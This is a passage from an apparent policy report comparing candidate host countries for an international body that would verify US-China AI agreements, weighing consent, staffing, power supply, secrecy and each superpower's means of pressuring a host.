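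Beijing could put pressure on both Manus and Meta without going through a Singaporean court. It had reportedly barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China, and Meta earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers. The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026) reported that by June Meta had cut Manus's staff off from its internal data systems. Deccan Chronicle's *Manus AI To Resume 'Independent' Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2B Deal* (2026) reported that in August Manus announced it would operate independently again and delete some user data going back to late December. Nobody outside the two companies can easily check what Meta's engineers learned in the meantime.

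Singapore did not object when China blocked the Meta-Manus deal. Chee Hong Tat, the national development minister, said in July that China's intervention had broken no Singaporean law and that his government respected the national security concerns of both China and the United States. He added that it is up to a technology company's home government to decide whether the company may move to Singapore, according to China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026).

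Some analysts quoted in Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn’t over. Manus may have just done it wrong* (2026) blame the companies for the episode. "Singapore-washing" is the practice of giving a Chinese-founded company a more global identity by basing it in Singapore, and many firms have done it patiently and without trouble. Manus moved in a hurry and then sold itself to one of China's main rivals in AI. Others interviewed there think Beijing has shown it can reach companies in Singapore when it chooses, and three Chinese AI companies were reportedly considering dismantling their overseas structures. Both views can be right, since a careful company can still do well in Singapore, but only by avoiding what either government would want to stop.

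Manus is an imperfect comparison for an attestor because Beijing never agreed to the sale, whereas an attestor would exist only if both governments had consented. But Beijing could apply the same kinds of pressure. It could stop a Chinese engineer on the attestor's staff at the airport on a visit home, and it already regards such people as carriers of strategic knowledge. Washington would have its own ways to put pressure on American staff and suppliers.

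Chee's rule that home governments decide what may leave would suit a site that tests a model and then deletes it, because each power could expect Singapore to make no claim on its secrets. The rule would be much less suited to Harack and colleagues' proposal to pool chips as collateral, because Singapore tends to defer to the owner's government.

### Meetings and secrets

The evidence so far suggests that the United States and China both trust Singapore as a place to meet, but that disputes arise when something valuable, such as a chip, a company or an engineer, stays there. Xi met Taiwan's president Ma Ying-jeou in Singapore in 2015, the first meeting between the leaders of the two sides since 1949, and Donald Trump met Kim Jong Un there in 2018. American and Chinese companies also compete openly in Singapore, while some leading American AI tools are not available in Hong Kong, as The Business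 Times' *Singapore courts AI firms in edge over its rival Hong Kong* (2026) notes.

Scientists at a conference bring only what they are willing to publish, but an attestor's files would be worth stealing for as long as they existed, and the host would have to protect them even from friendly countries.

Singapore has some of the practical means. It has hosted the secretariat of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum to which the United States and China both belong, since 1993, and Interpol runs a large centre there, so the government has experience granting immunities to international bodies. Its universities and AI Safety Institute could supply some inspectors, although the pool is small and American and Chinese developers are hiring from it too. Electricity is the tighter limit. Singapore paused new data centres between 2019 and 2022 because they were using about 7% of its power. The whole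 industry has roughly 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about as much as one of the largest planned AI sites in the United States. Singapore could easily host a few racks for checking samples, but not 30% of a superpower's AI chips.

Singapore's law would need more work. The police can, with the public prosecutor's authority, require people to hand over the keys to encrypted data, and the government can detain people without trial on security grounds. A headquarters agreement would have to explicitly exempt the attestor's staff and machines from both powers. Singapore's government could probably conclude such a treaty within months, whereas Swiss voters could reject one in a referendum.

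Singapore's record on intelligence is harder to judge than Switzerland's because much less of it is public. In 2013 newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by the former American intelligence contractor Edward Snowden, that Singapore had helped the United States and its partners tap undersea cables. Malaysia summoned Singapore's envoy, and Singapore's foreign minister said the country had no interest in harming its friends. No parliamentary inquiry like the GPDel's followed. Chinese officials can read in some detail what Swiss officers did with Crypto AG and work out what to guard against, but they would have to guess what Singapore has done and would probably assume the worst.

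American officials would have worries too. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, which would be responsible for the security of a site there, has been building closer ties with China's police. The ministry says its minister, K. Shanmugam, agreed during a visit to Beijing to more regular exchanges with China's minister of public security. The subjects were scams and drug trafficking, which are ordinary police matters, but the relationship would come up in any American security review.

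Shanmugam also disclosed in July 2025 that a hacking group, UNC3886, was attacking Singapore's critical infrastructure. The American security firm Mandiant links the group to China. Singapore's government declined to name a country, and the Chinese embassy rejected the connection. This reticence helps Singapore keep working with everyone, but it would be dangerous in the host of an attestor, because a rival whose information had been stolen would need to know at once. The agreement should require Singapore to report every intrusion to both governments at the same time and with the same evidence, and leave the question of who was responsible to them.

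With that rule in place, Singapore could take on a role larger than hosting a conference but smaller than hosting a data centre. It could store each side's cryptographic commitments, which would be of little use to a thief. It could also include a trial of Amodo's and Lucid Computing's devices in its next scientific exchange. American chips for the trial would need a licence, and the US government's decision would be an early sign of how much verification it would allow in Singapore.

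## Which other states could serve, and how do they compare?

Austria is the closest alternative to Switzerland. Its parliament declared permanent neutrality in a constitutional law of October 1955, which bars the country from joining military alliances or hosting foreign military bases. Vienna is already home to two organizations that verify commitments on nuclear weapons. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) monitors for nuclear explosions.

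### Austria and its inspectors

The United States and China signed the 1996 test-ban treaty but have not ratified it, so it is not in force. The CTBTO still runs about 300 monitoring stations, including some in those two countries. Its analysts in Vienna process the data, and member governments decide for themselves whether an explosion was a nuclear test.

In February 2026 an American official accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The CTBTO's head replied that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear explosion that day. The organisation later added that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded two very small tremors, 12 seconds apart, which were too weak for it to identify the cause. The network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, so it could not settle a dispute about a smaller one. An AI attestor in Vienna would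 have the same problem if the agreement set a limit below what its instruments could measure.

Austria's weakness as a neutral host in Beijing's view is its membership of the European Union, which it joined in 1995. EU sanctions require unanimity, so Austria can veto them, but it must apply any that pass. It applied the 2021 sanctions over Xinjiang, which Switzerland did not adopt. The EU also often speaks for Austria on AI. EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the EU's statement to a UN meeting in July, was made on behalf of all the member states. The EU has also joined Pax Silica.

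Austrian officials have experience hosting inspectors, and the IAEA has its own laboratories at Seibersdorf, outside Vienna. The country has few engineers who have worked on frontier models. It also has a poor record of preventing espionage. In 2004 the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had listened to the phone calls of Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, in search of grounds to remove him. Austrian law long punished espionage only if it harmed Austria, which gave little protection to the international organisations in Vienna. The government proposed widening the law after police arrested a former Austrian intelligence officer in March 2024 on suspicion of spying for Russia.

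### Why Sweden and Finland dropped out

Ten years ago, a list of neutral hosts would have included Sweden and Finland. Sweden had kept out of wars since 1814, and Finland had stayed out of Western alliances since its 1948 treaty with the Soviet Union. Neither had a constitutional ban on joining military alliances, as Austria does. Both had joined the EU in 1995 and trained with NATO, and their governments already preferred the term "militarily non-aligned" to "neutral".

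Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 convinced Finland and Sweden that a country without allies might have to fight alone, and they applied to join NATO that May. Finland joined in April 2023 and Sweden in March 2024. NATO members treat an attack on one as an attack on all, so neither country can now promise to stay out of a war involving the United States. In July 2024, NATO's leaders, including Finland's and Sweden's, also called China a "decisive enabler" of Russia's war.

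States that have given up neutrality can still host meetings, as Sweden did for the American and Chinese trade negotiators in 2025. But a host whose neutrality is only a policy can give it up within months when its own safety is at stake. Austria's parliament would need a two-thirds majority to end the country's neutrality.

### Gulf money and Gulf power

The United Arab Emirates has the electricity that Singapore lacks. In May 2025 the UAE and the Trump administration announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, more than three times the capacity of Singapore's whole data-centre industry.

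The UAE got American chips by giving up Chinese equipment. G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, is chaired by the national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, and had used Huawei hardware. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that it was phasing out Chinese hardware because "we cannot work with both sides". In January 2024 a congressional committee asked the US Commerce Department to investigate G42, which soon announced that it had sold its Chinese investments. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company that April and took a seat on its board. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports to G42 of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips.

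This made business sense, but it makes the UAE a poor place for a neutral data centre. The bargain was meant to keep China away from American chips, and such a centre would need Chinese inspectors next to them. The region is also dangerous. Drones hit Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, during the war with Iran.

Another problem is that some governments that could sponsor an attestor partly own the companies it would inspect. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund, has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund and Singapore's fund GIC have also invested in Anthropic. The agreement could require a sponsor to sell such shares, or at least disclose them.

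Qatar's strength is mediation. It hosted the talks that led to the 2020 agreement between the United States and the Taliban, and with Pakistan it mediated between Washington and Tehran in 2026. But it also hosts Al Udeid, the largest American base in the Middle East, which Chinese officials would almost certainly consider when deciding where to send a model. Mediating also does not guarantee a country's safety. On 9 September 2025 Israel, a close American partner, bombed a building in Doha where Hamas officials had gathered to discuss an American ceasefire proposal. Qatar continued to mediate after receiving a security guarantee from President Trump. It could carry messages between Washington and Beijing, but it has few AI specialists to do the verification.

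### India and Pakistan

India has the best record of service as a neutral. It chaired the commission on Korean prisoners and the three commissions in Indochina, and it has far more software engineers than any other candidate. Its obstacle is a border dispute with China that led to war in October 1962.

In June 2020 a border clash killed 20 Indian and at least four Chinese soldiers, and India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps. The two armies agreed on patrols in 2024 and relations have improved, but the border is still unsettled. India joined Pax Silica in February 2026, during the AI summit it hosted in Delhi. At the summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the chip rule Trump withdrew had put India in a "supposed second tier" (Kratsios 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

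If each rival chose its own inspector, as states do with protecting powers, the United States might choose India and China might choose Pakistan. But China would be unlikely to let Indian engineers into its data centres, and the United States would probably refuse Pakistani inspectors.

Pakistan is nevertheless the only candidate that has carried secret messages between Washington and Beijing when the two had no diplomatic relations. In July 1971, Henry Kissinger flew to Beijing from Islamabad while reporters thought he was ill. Pakistan now buys about four-fifths of its imported weapons from China, and its foreign minister signed the agreement on China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2026.

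Pakistan has the worst record with secret technology of any candidate. The metallurgist A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. After Khan confessed in 2004, the government pardoned him and would not let foreign investigators question him. Pakistan could be a messenger again, but it is hard to imagine an American company showing a model to Pakistani inspectors.

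### An organisation with a neutral address

The choice of host country would matter less if the attestor belonged to an international organisation that only had its offices there. Austria hosts the IAEA but does not direct its inspectors, and the OPCW has worked for almost 30 years in The Hague, in a NATO country, with China and Russia as members. Such an organisation can recruit worldwide and could move if its host became hostile. Governments would then have to trust whoever controls the organisation, and the IAEA is a less helpful precedent for that problem than its popularity suggests.

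The IAEA mainly checks countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and they let the agency inspect only civilian sites that they offer. An AI agency would have to inspect its two most powerful members without letting them choose the sites, which the IAEA has never done in either country.

International staff may also have other employers. The UN commission that disarmed Iraq in the 1990s borrowed most of its inspectors from governments. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's work as cover to intercept Iraqi military communications. The commission never recovered, and its successor put its inspectors on the UN's payroll. An AI attestor should employ its inspectors directly from the start.

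An organisation can also own property on a host's territory. Since 2019 the IAEA has kept 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in eastern Kazakhstan as a reserve for countries whose reactor fuel runs short. The agency owns the uranium and Kazakhstan guards it. Harack and colleagues' proposal to store chips on neutral ground is similar, except that the chips would belong to rivals who might want them back.

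Kazakhstan is also worth considering. Tanner and colleagues list it among the countries that joined the American-led Pax Silica in June 2026, and *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, names its minister for AI among those who signed the WAICO agreement in July. Few governments have done both. But Kazakhstan is in a military alliance with Russia, whose troops helped put down unrest there in January 2022, and it has little AI expertise.

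### Who would control an AI agency

The fullest draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the American group where Cankaya works. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Its article on institutions covers control at length but does not name a headquarters.

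An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would set policy and pay for the work, and could act only by consensus. Below it, a technical body under a Director-General would track chips and monitor their use, and either power could veto the body's decisions. The Director-General would serve four years, renewable once, and the Council could recall him or her earlier. In an emergency the Director-General could tighten the limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

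The Council would also approve challenge inspections. As the article is worded, China could therefore block an inspection of a Chinese site, and the United States could block one of an American site. This would repeat the Korean deadlock with two members instead of four. To remedy this, Scher and colleagues propose that each power continue to verify the other by its own means, as under the INF Treaty. They acknowledge that the political will for any of this does not yet exist.

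The draft would leave a neutral host little to do. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need two years at full speed to reach the banned total of 10²⁴. Because the threshold is so low, inspectors would work in data centres all over the world, and the headquarters would do only office work. A third country's best chance of a significant role is probably to supply the Director-General, since neither power would readily give that job to the other's citizen.

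Belfield would instead build an International AI Agency out of the existing network of AI safety institutes and the AI summits. National regulators would check the companies, and the agency would harmonise and monitor the regulators. A companion treaty would stop countries without a certified system from importing the most advanced chips. The countries that make and export chips would therefore hold the power to punish, wherever the agency had its offices. China does not belong to the network of institutes and is the main target of the export controls the treaty would build on, so it would probably see the scheme as American. Belfield expects the scheme to take years or decades.

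In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries, including Germany and Canada, and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026) reports that the United States did not join and that the idea resembles one from Anthropic.

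### What Washington and Beijing say about global bodies

Kratsios stated the American position in Delhi: "We totally reject global governance of AI." He also accused the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance of spreading fear. He had told the UN much the same in September 2025, Axios (2025) reported. This was a change from earlier that year, when, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, US officials declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration but did not explicitly reject global governance.

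Little has changed in 2026. When all 193 UN members met in Geneva in July for the Global Dialogue, the United States sent a White House adviser to speak and, according to Tanner and colleagues, took part only at working level. In September Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Gold (2026) contrasted this stance even with Xi's in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*.

But the United States objects to institutions more than to cooperation. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reported that the State Department was still talking to allies about coordination. Trump also agreed to the dialogue and incident channel with Xi the same week he dismissed AI safety. Global Times reported that the first round of that dialogue took place in the United States, so the two governments did not need a third country even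 as a venue.

China, unlike the United States, favours a central role for the UN. Its ambassador in Geneva told the Global Dialogue that the UN should be the main channel, and that countries should be free to choose AI products without pressure to take sides (Xinhua, *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue*, 2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes Beijing as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. Beijing risks little by taking this position while Washington refuses, and the position does not show whether China would admit a UN inspector to a data centre in Guizhou.

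The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) would be an unlikely inspector because its seat is in Shanghai, which Washington would find hard to accept. China's foreign ministry describes it as an independent intergovernmental body for cooperation and governance. The founding signatories include Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), and more countries have signed since, including Iran and Vietnam (Fudan University, 2026). In November, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that a Chinese spokesman had said that WAICO had 38 founding members, that China was the first to ratify, and that the work would focus on building skills in developing countries. Participants in Tanner and colleagues' discussion noted that no Western government had signed and thought WAICO was more about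 optics than commitments.

Few arrangements would satisfy both governments. Washington will deal with Beijing but not with a global regulator, and Beijing would like any arrangement to carry the UN's name. A small body that the two governments set up by treaty, with its own staff and an office in Geneva or Vienna, might suit both if the UN only registered the treaty.

### The candidates compared

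The second test, how much a Prover can withhold, depends on the job as well as the country, so the table gives the most sensitive job each candidate could plausibly do.

| Candidate | Would both rivals consent, and for how long? | Most sensitive plausible job | Could it staff, power and secure the work? | Would it protect the secrets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Perhaps. Both negotiate there, but Beijing cannot know what Bern would do about future sanctions. | Legal seat and hearings, with no weights or tests on site | Yes, on a small scale. It has engineers who have trained a large model. | Doubtful. Its immunities are strong, but its intelligence service kept quiet about Crypto AG. |
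| Singapore | Perhaps. It works with both, but American forces use its bases. | Storing commitments and running device trials | Partly. It has able testers and little spare electricity. | Unclear. Police powers are broad and little of its intelligence record is public. |
| Austria | Perhaps. Both accept Vienna as a seat for nuclear bodies, but EU sanctions bind it. | Legal seat, and processing of readings from monitors elsewhere | Partly. It has long experience with inspectors and few frontier AI engineers. | Doubtful. Foreign services have spied on the organisations in Vienna. |
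| Sweden and Finland | Not for inspection, since both are now in NATO. | A venue for talks | Yes. Both have strong engineers and cheap power. | Not from Beijing's point of view, because they share intelligence with allies. |
| United Arab Emirates | Unlikely. G42 gave up Chinese equipment to get American chips. | A venue for talks | Partly. Power is plentiful, but drones hit data centres there in 2026. | Doubtful. A state fund owns shares in the companies under inspection. |
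| Qatar | Yes for mediation, probably not for a site, because of the American base. | Carrying messages and drafting compromises | No. It has few specialists, and Israel bombed Doha in 2025. | Untested with technical secrets, though it is a practised mediator. |
| India | Unlikely. Its border dispute with China is unsettled. | Technical work away from Chinese sites | Yes. It has the largest pool of engineers. | Beijing would assume that secrets reached Washington. |
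| Pakistan | Only as a messenger. It depends on Chinese weapons. | Carrying messages, as in 1971 | No. It has little frontier AI expertise. | No. A. Q. Khan's network sold nuclear technology abroad. |
| Kazakhstan | Perhaps. It has joined both powers' AI groupings, but it is Russia's military ally. | Guarding equipment that an international body owns | Partly. It guards the IAEA's uranium but has few AI specialists. | Doubtful, given its security ties with Russia. |
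| International organisation in a neutral city | Not while Washington rejects global AI bodies. A body created by the two rivals alone has better prospects. | On-site inspection, if its charter allows | Yes in time, if it can pay enough to recruit worldwide. | Better if it employs its own staff. Borrowed inspectors compromised the UN's work in Iraq. |

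## How could the United States or China bend a host, and what would limit the damage?

Every candidate host relies on the United States, China or both for chips, export markets or weapons. That leaves it open to pressure to leak what the attestor holds, stop the checks or falsify a result. Stopping the checks is easiest, since the host may only have to leave a visa application unanswered. Falsifying a result is hardest, because both rivals inspect the machines and receive the same output.

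A government that was breaking the agreement would want the checks to stop before they exposed it, and even a government that was complying might want a look at its rival's model.

### American control over chips

The AI Diffusion Rule, the January 2025 chip rule that Washington dropped that May, left Switzerland, Austria and Singapore out of its most trusted tier. Ireland was the only militarily neutral country in that tier, which also included the Netherlands, Sweden and Finland. The tier's membership still suggests a problem for any verification site, because the countries to which Washington would most readily send chips are mostly its allies, which Beijing has the least reason to trust.

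The current rules took effect on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. The new rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. Its licence requirement covers Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts recipients that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. Switzerland and Austria are not on the list, so Switzerland now has an advantage over Singapore that it lacked in January 2025. But the commerce secretary can add countries without a vote in Congress, after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

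The worldwide licence requirement for data centres that supply heavy computing to Chinese companies applies only above a threshold. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts it at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its arithmetic. About 760 Nvidia H100 chips would reach that level. A site with two or three racks for checking samples would probably stay below it, but if the pooled chips that Harack and colleagues propose were American, China's share would far exceed it.

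American officials could argue that running a Chinese developer's model for a safety test counts as supplying computing "for" that developer. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold also applies to the combined total of linked data centres, meaning sites that share work and copy data as one system. Several small verification sites in different countries could cross it together. The rule also covers later changes of use, so chips that reached a site legally could need a new licence once the site began serving Chinese companies on that scale. Buying chips made in Asia would not avoid the problem, because the United States claims authority over advanced chips made anywhere with American technology.

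In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release, the Bureau says the rule targets remote computing through data centres in third countries. A neutral data centre would fit that description. The Bureau also threatens import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower export control status for governments that tolerate evasion.

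The rule exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use, because these don't pose the same security threat. Washington could write a similar exemption for a verification site that both governments had approved. The Bureau is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027, so a prospective host could request this exemption now.

### Vendors, banks and tariffs

A site that already has its chips still depends on their maker. Confidential computing on Nvidia's chips relies on certificates that Nvidia issues and can revoke. If Washington ordered Nvidia to stop serving the site, the machines would still run, but Beijing would find it harder to confirm that they were genuine and running the agreed code.

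Something similar happened to Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The United States sanctioned him in February 2025, after the Court had issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The Associated Press reported that May that he had lost access to his Microsoft email and that his British bank accounts were blocked. Microsoft said it had not suspended its services to the Court as a whole. The United States later sanctioned several of the Court's judges. The Court's headquarters agreement with the Netherlands did not help Khan, because the Dutch government could not oblige an American company or a British bank to serve him.

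An attestor's staff would face the same risk if they reported that an American laboratory had broken a limit. Sanctions on a few people might be enough, since banks and suppliers often avoid anyone connected with a sanctioned person.

Tariffs put pressure on the whole host country, as the 39% US rate on Swiss goods did in 2025. They would bring exporters into the dispute, most of whom would have no stake in the verification site.

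### What Beijing could withhold

China's strongest material lever is rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets, lasers and electronics. It refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven of them. That October it added more and extended the controls to goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, an approach similar to US controls on chips. The October measures also included case-by-case review of exports intended for the most advanced chips or for AI with possible military uses. Equipment for a verification site could easily fall into either category.

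After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China paused the October measures for a year. On 9 November 2026 it extended the pause by only two months, to 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). China still requires the licences it introduced in April 2025. It has also paused a ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January (*China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026).

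A verification site would use very little of these materials. Its disk drives and cooling fans contain small magnets, and the glass fibres in Cankaya's splitters typically contain traces of germanium. The operator could buy several years' supply in advance. A cut-off would hurt the host's manufacturers much more, and they would complain to their government, so in practice rare earth controls would work much like a tariff.

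Beijing can apply pressure more selectively through market access. In April 2025 China put 11 American companies on its "unreliable entity list", which bars them from trade with China and from new investment there. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) reports that the ministry has paused these measures too, and that Chinese companies can apply to deal with the listed firms. The ministry can therefore control how much a listing hurts by approving or refusing each application. It could list the company that built an attestor's network taps, and other suppliers might then refuse the work.

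The United States has paused a comparable measure, the "Affiliates Rule", which would extend the restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms they own at least half of. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends the rule until 10 January 2027, when China's pause on its October controls also ends. Unless the two governments extend the pauses again, both measures will return at almost the same time. A host that signed an agreement this winter would be relying on a truce that the two sides last renewed for only two months.

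### People within reach

Chinese authorities can stop a person from leaving the country over an investigation or even a civil dispute. They reportedly did this to two of Manus's founders, and in July 2025 China's foreign ministry confirmed that a Wells Fargo banker could not leave because she was involved in a criminal case.

Canada's experience was worse. In December 2018 it arrested Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of Huawei, after the United States requested her extradition under a treaty between the two countries. Nine days later China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor, in retaliation. It held them for more than 1,000 days and released them in September 2021, within hours of Meng leaving Canada under a deal with American prosecutors.

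An attestor's inspectors would routinely travel to Chinese data centres, where their own country's headquarters agreement would not protect them. The main agreement would have to oblige both rivals to grant inspectors immunity on their territory, as the Korean armistice did. Even then, Beijing could detain an inspector's business partner or relative. Inspectors with family in China or the United States would be easier to pressure, but excluding them all would rule out many of the best engineers.

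### The Netherlands, squeezed from both sides

The Netherlands shows how these levers work together on a rich country with strong courts. It could not serve as a neutral host, since it belongs to NATO and the EU and joined the American-led Pax Silica in June 2026 (Martindale 2026, *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win*). But both powers need the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips.

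American officials began lobbying the Dutch government in 2018 to keep ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines out of China, and ASML has never shipped one there. In June 2023 the Dutch government announced that ASML would also need licences to export some of its older deep ultraviolet machines. Three days later China announced that exports of gallium and germanium would need licences, which many people saw as a response to the United States and its allies. Around the end of 2023 the Dutch government partly revoked a licence it had already granted.

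In October 2023 the United States used its own rules, without waiting for Dutch consent, to restrict two more models of ASML machine that Dutch law did not yet restrict. The Dutch government took over the licensing of those models in September 2024, but only after adopting much the same restriction.

Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would press allies to copy American controls on chipmaking equipment or face American restrictions themselves. It would also bar ASML from servicing machines that Chinese customers have already bought (Quell 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that his country "will not be dictated to". The Dutch government had already called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

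ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. The MATCH Act's sponsors want to attach it to the annual defence bill this month, and Sjoerdsma is preparing for it to pass. The Netherlands faces this dispute even though it joined Pax Silica.

### The fight over Nexperia

The second Dutch case moved much faster. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes cheap, simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. The United States blacklisted its Chinese owner, Wingtech, in December 2024. Court papers show that American officials told the Dutch foreign ministry in June 2025 that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, to escape the coming restrictions.

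Washington issued the Affiliates Rule at the end of September 2025. On 30 September the Dutch economy minister gained a veto over Nexperia's major decisions by using a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods, which no minister had used before. About a week later an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang. The Dutch government said it feared that Nexperia's technology would leave Europe, and denied that it had acted under American pressure. The denial is hard to judge from the timing, because the government had its own worries about Zhang's management but also knew what Washington wanted.

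China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. About 70% of the company's shipments had come from its factory in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Carmakers soon ran short of chips, and Honda cut production in North America. After Trump and Xi met at the end of October, Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule and China let some exports resume. The Dutch minister suspended the order on 19 November, seven weeks after issuing it.

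Nexperia has not recovered. Its European side stopped sending silicon wafers to Dongguan, and its Chinese side found other suppliers. In September 2026 a Chinese court froze about $300 million of Nexperia's assets (Yicai Global's *Wingtech Secures Freeze on Dutch Chipmaker Nexperia's China Assets Amid Control Battle*, 2026). Wingtech is seeking 8 billion yuan (about $1.1 billion) in damages (China Daily's *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia*, 2026). Nexperia is seeking $2 billion in Amsterdam, alleging that the defendants built a separate supply chain in China, which Wingtech denies (Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*, 2026).

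China's commerce ministry said in July that the Chinese and Dutch governments had agreed to help the companies settle (Wang, 2026, *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss*). By November, the court-appointed officials in charge of Nexperia were sounding out investors. Wingtech accuses them of proposing to split off the Chinese operations, but they deny planning to divide the company (Evertiq, 2026, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*).

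The Dutch minister's law had been on the books for over 70 years, and foreign investors had no reason to expect that anyone would use it. Most countries have similar emergency powers, so a headquarters agreement should exempt the attestor's equipment from all of them, including those never used. The agreement should also avoid depending on any device whose production needs factories on both sides. Nexperia's European plants made the wafers and its Chinese plant turned them into finished chips, so either side could halt production.

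Neither power appears to have punished the OPCW, which is in The Hague, for the Dutch quarrels over ASML and Nexperia. The United States did sanction the International Criminal Court, also in The Hague, but in response to the Court's own decisions. An attestor's own findings might therefore put it at more risk than its host's trade disputes would, although two cases are thin evidence.

### Taking the levers away

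The most important protection is to ensure the host has nothing useful to steal. Harack and colleagues describe a gateway that uses keys from both the Prover and the Verifier to encrypt everything leaving a site. Neither rival can read the output alone, and a copy would be useless to the host. This makes pressure on the host to spy less effective, but it doesn't stop the host from turning away technicians.

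The right to wipe data makes seizing a site by force less useful. The quickest method is to store everything encrypted and destroy only the keys, which takes a moment however large the files are. If the keys were held in memory that loses its contents without power, cutting the electricity before a raid would make the data unreadable. One rival could still trigger a wipe on a pretext, so the parties would want to keep their cryptographic commitments elsewhere and be able to start again from them.

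Spare hardware stored on site limits the damage from restrictive export licensing, customs delays, vendor boycotts and rare earth controls. For illustration, if a site runs 200 chips and one in ten fails each year, it would need about 100 spares to last five years, plus some extra in case more fail than expected. The United States and China would both have to seal the storeroom and test random units from it, since chips left untouched for years are a good target for tampering.

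Spares do not replace the vendor's software and certificates. The parties could agree on one version of the software and keep their own copies of everything needed to check a chip's identity, but they would then go without security fixes. American law would also still apply to the spares after delivery. Washington should therefore license the whole store at the outset for the life of the agreement, and the agreement should treat a later withdrawal of the licence as a breach. Washington could still withdraw it, but could not present this as routine trade policy.

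Paying in advance weakens a threat to withhold funds. Fifty inspectors on $500,000 a year, the low end of what senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn, would cost $125 million over five years, a small sum for either government. The parties should deposit all of it at the start rather than add to it over time, since Iran eventually stopped topping up the account that paid claims against it in The Hague. Because dollar payments usually pass through American banks, the money would be safer in other currencies at two or more central banks. Sanctions on individual staff could still make it hard to pay them.

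Naming a successor host in advance weakens the threat of expulsion, which North Korea used against two members of the armistice commission. The successor would need an equipped building that both rivals had already inspected. Otherwise the move would take years, and the first host would know that. The successor should also depend on different markets and suppliers from the first host, because the same pressure would probably close both if they shared them.

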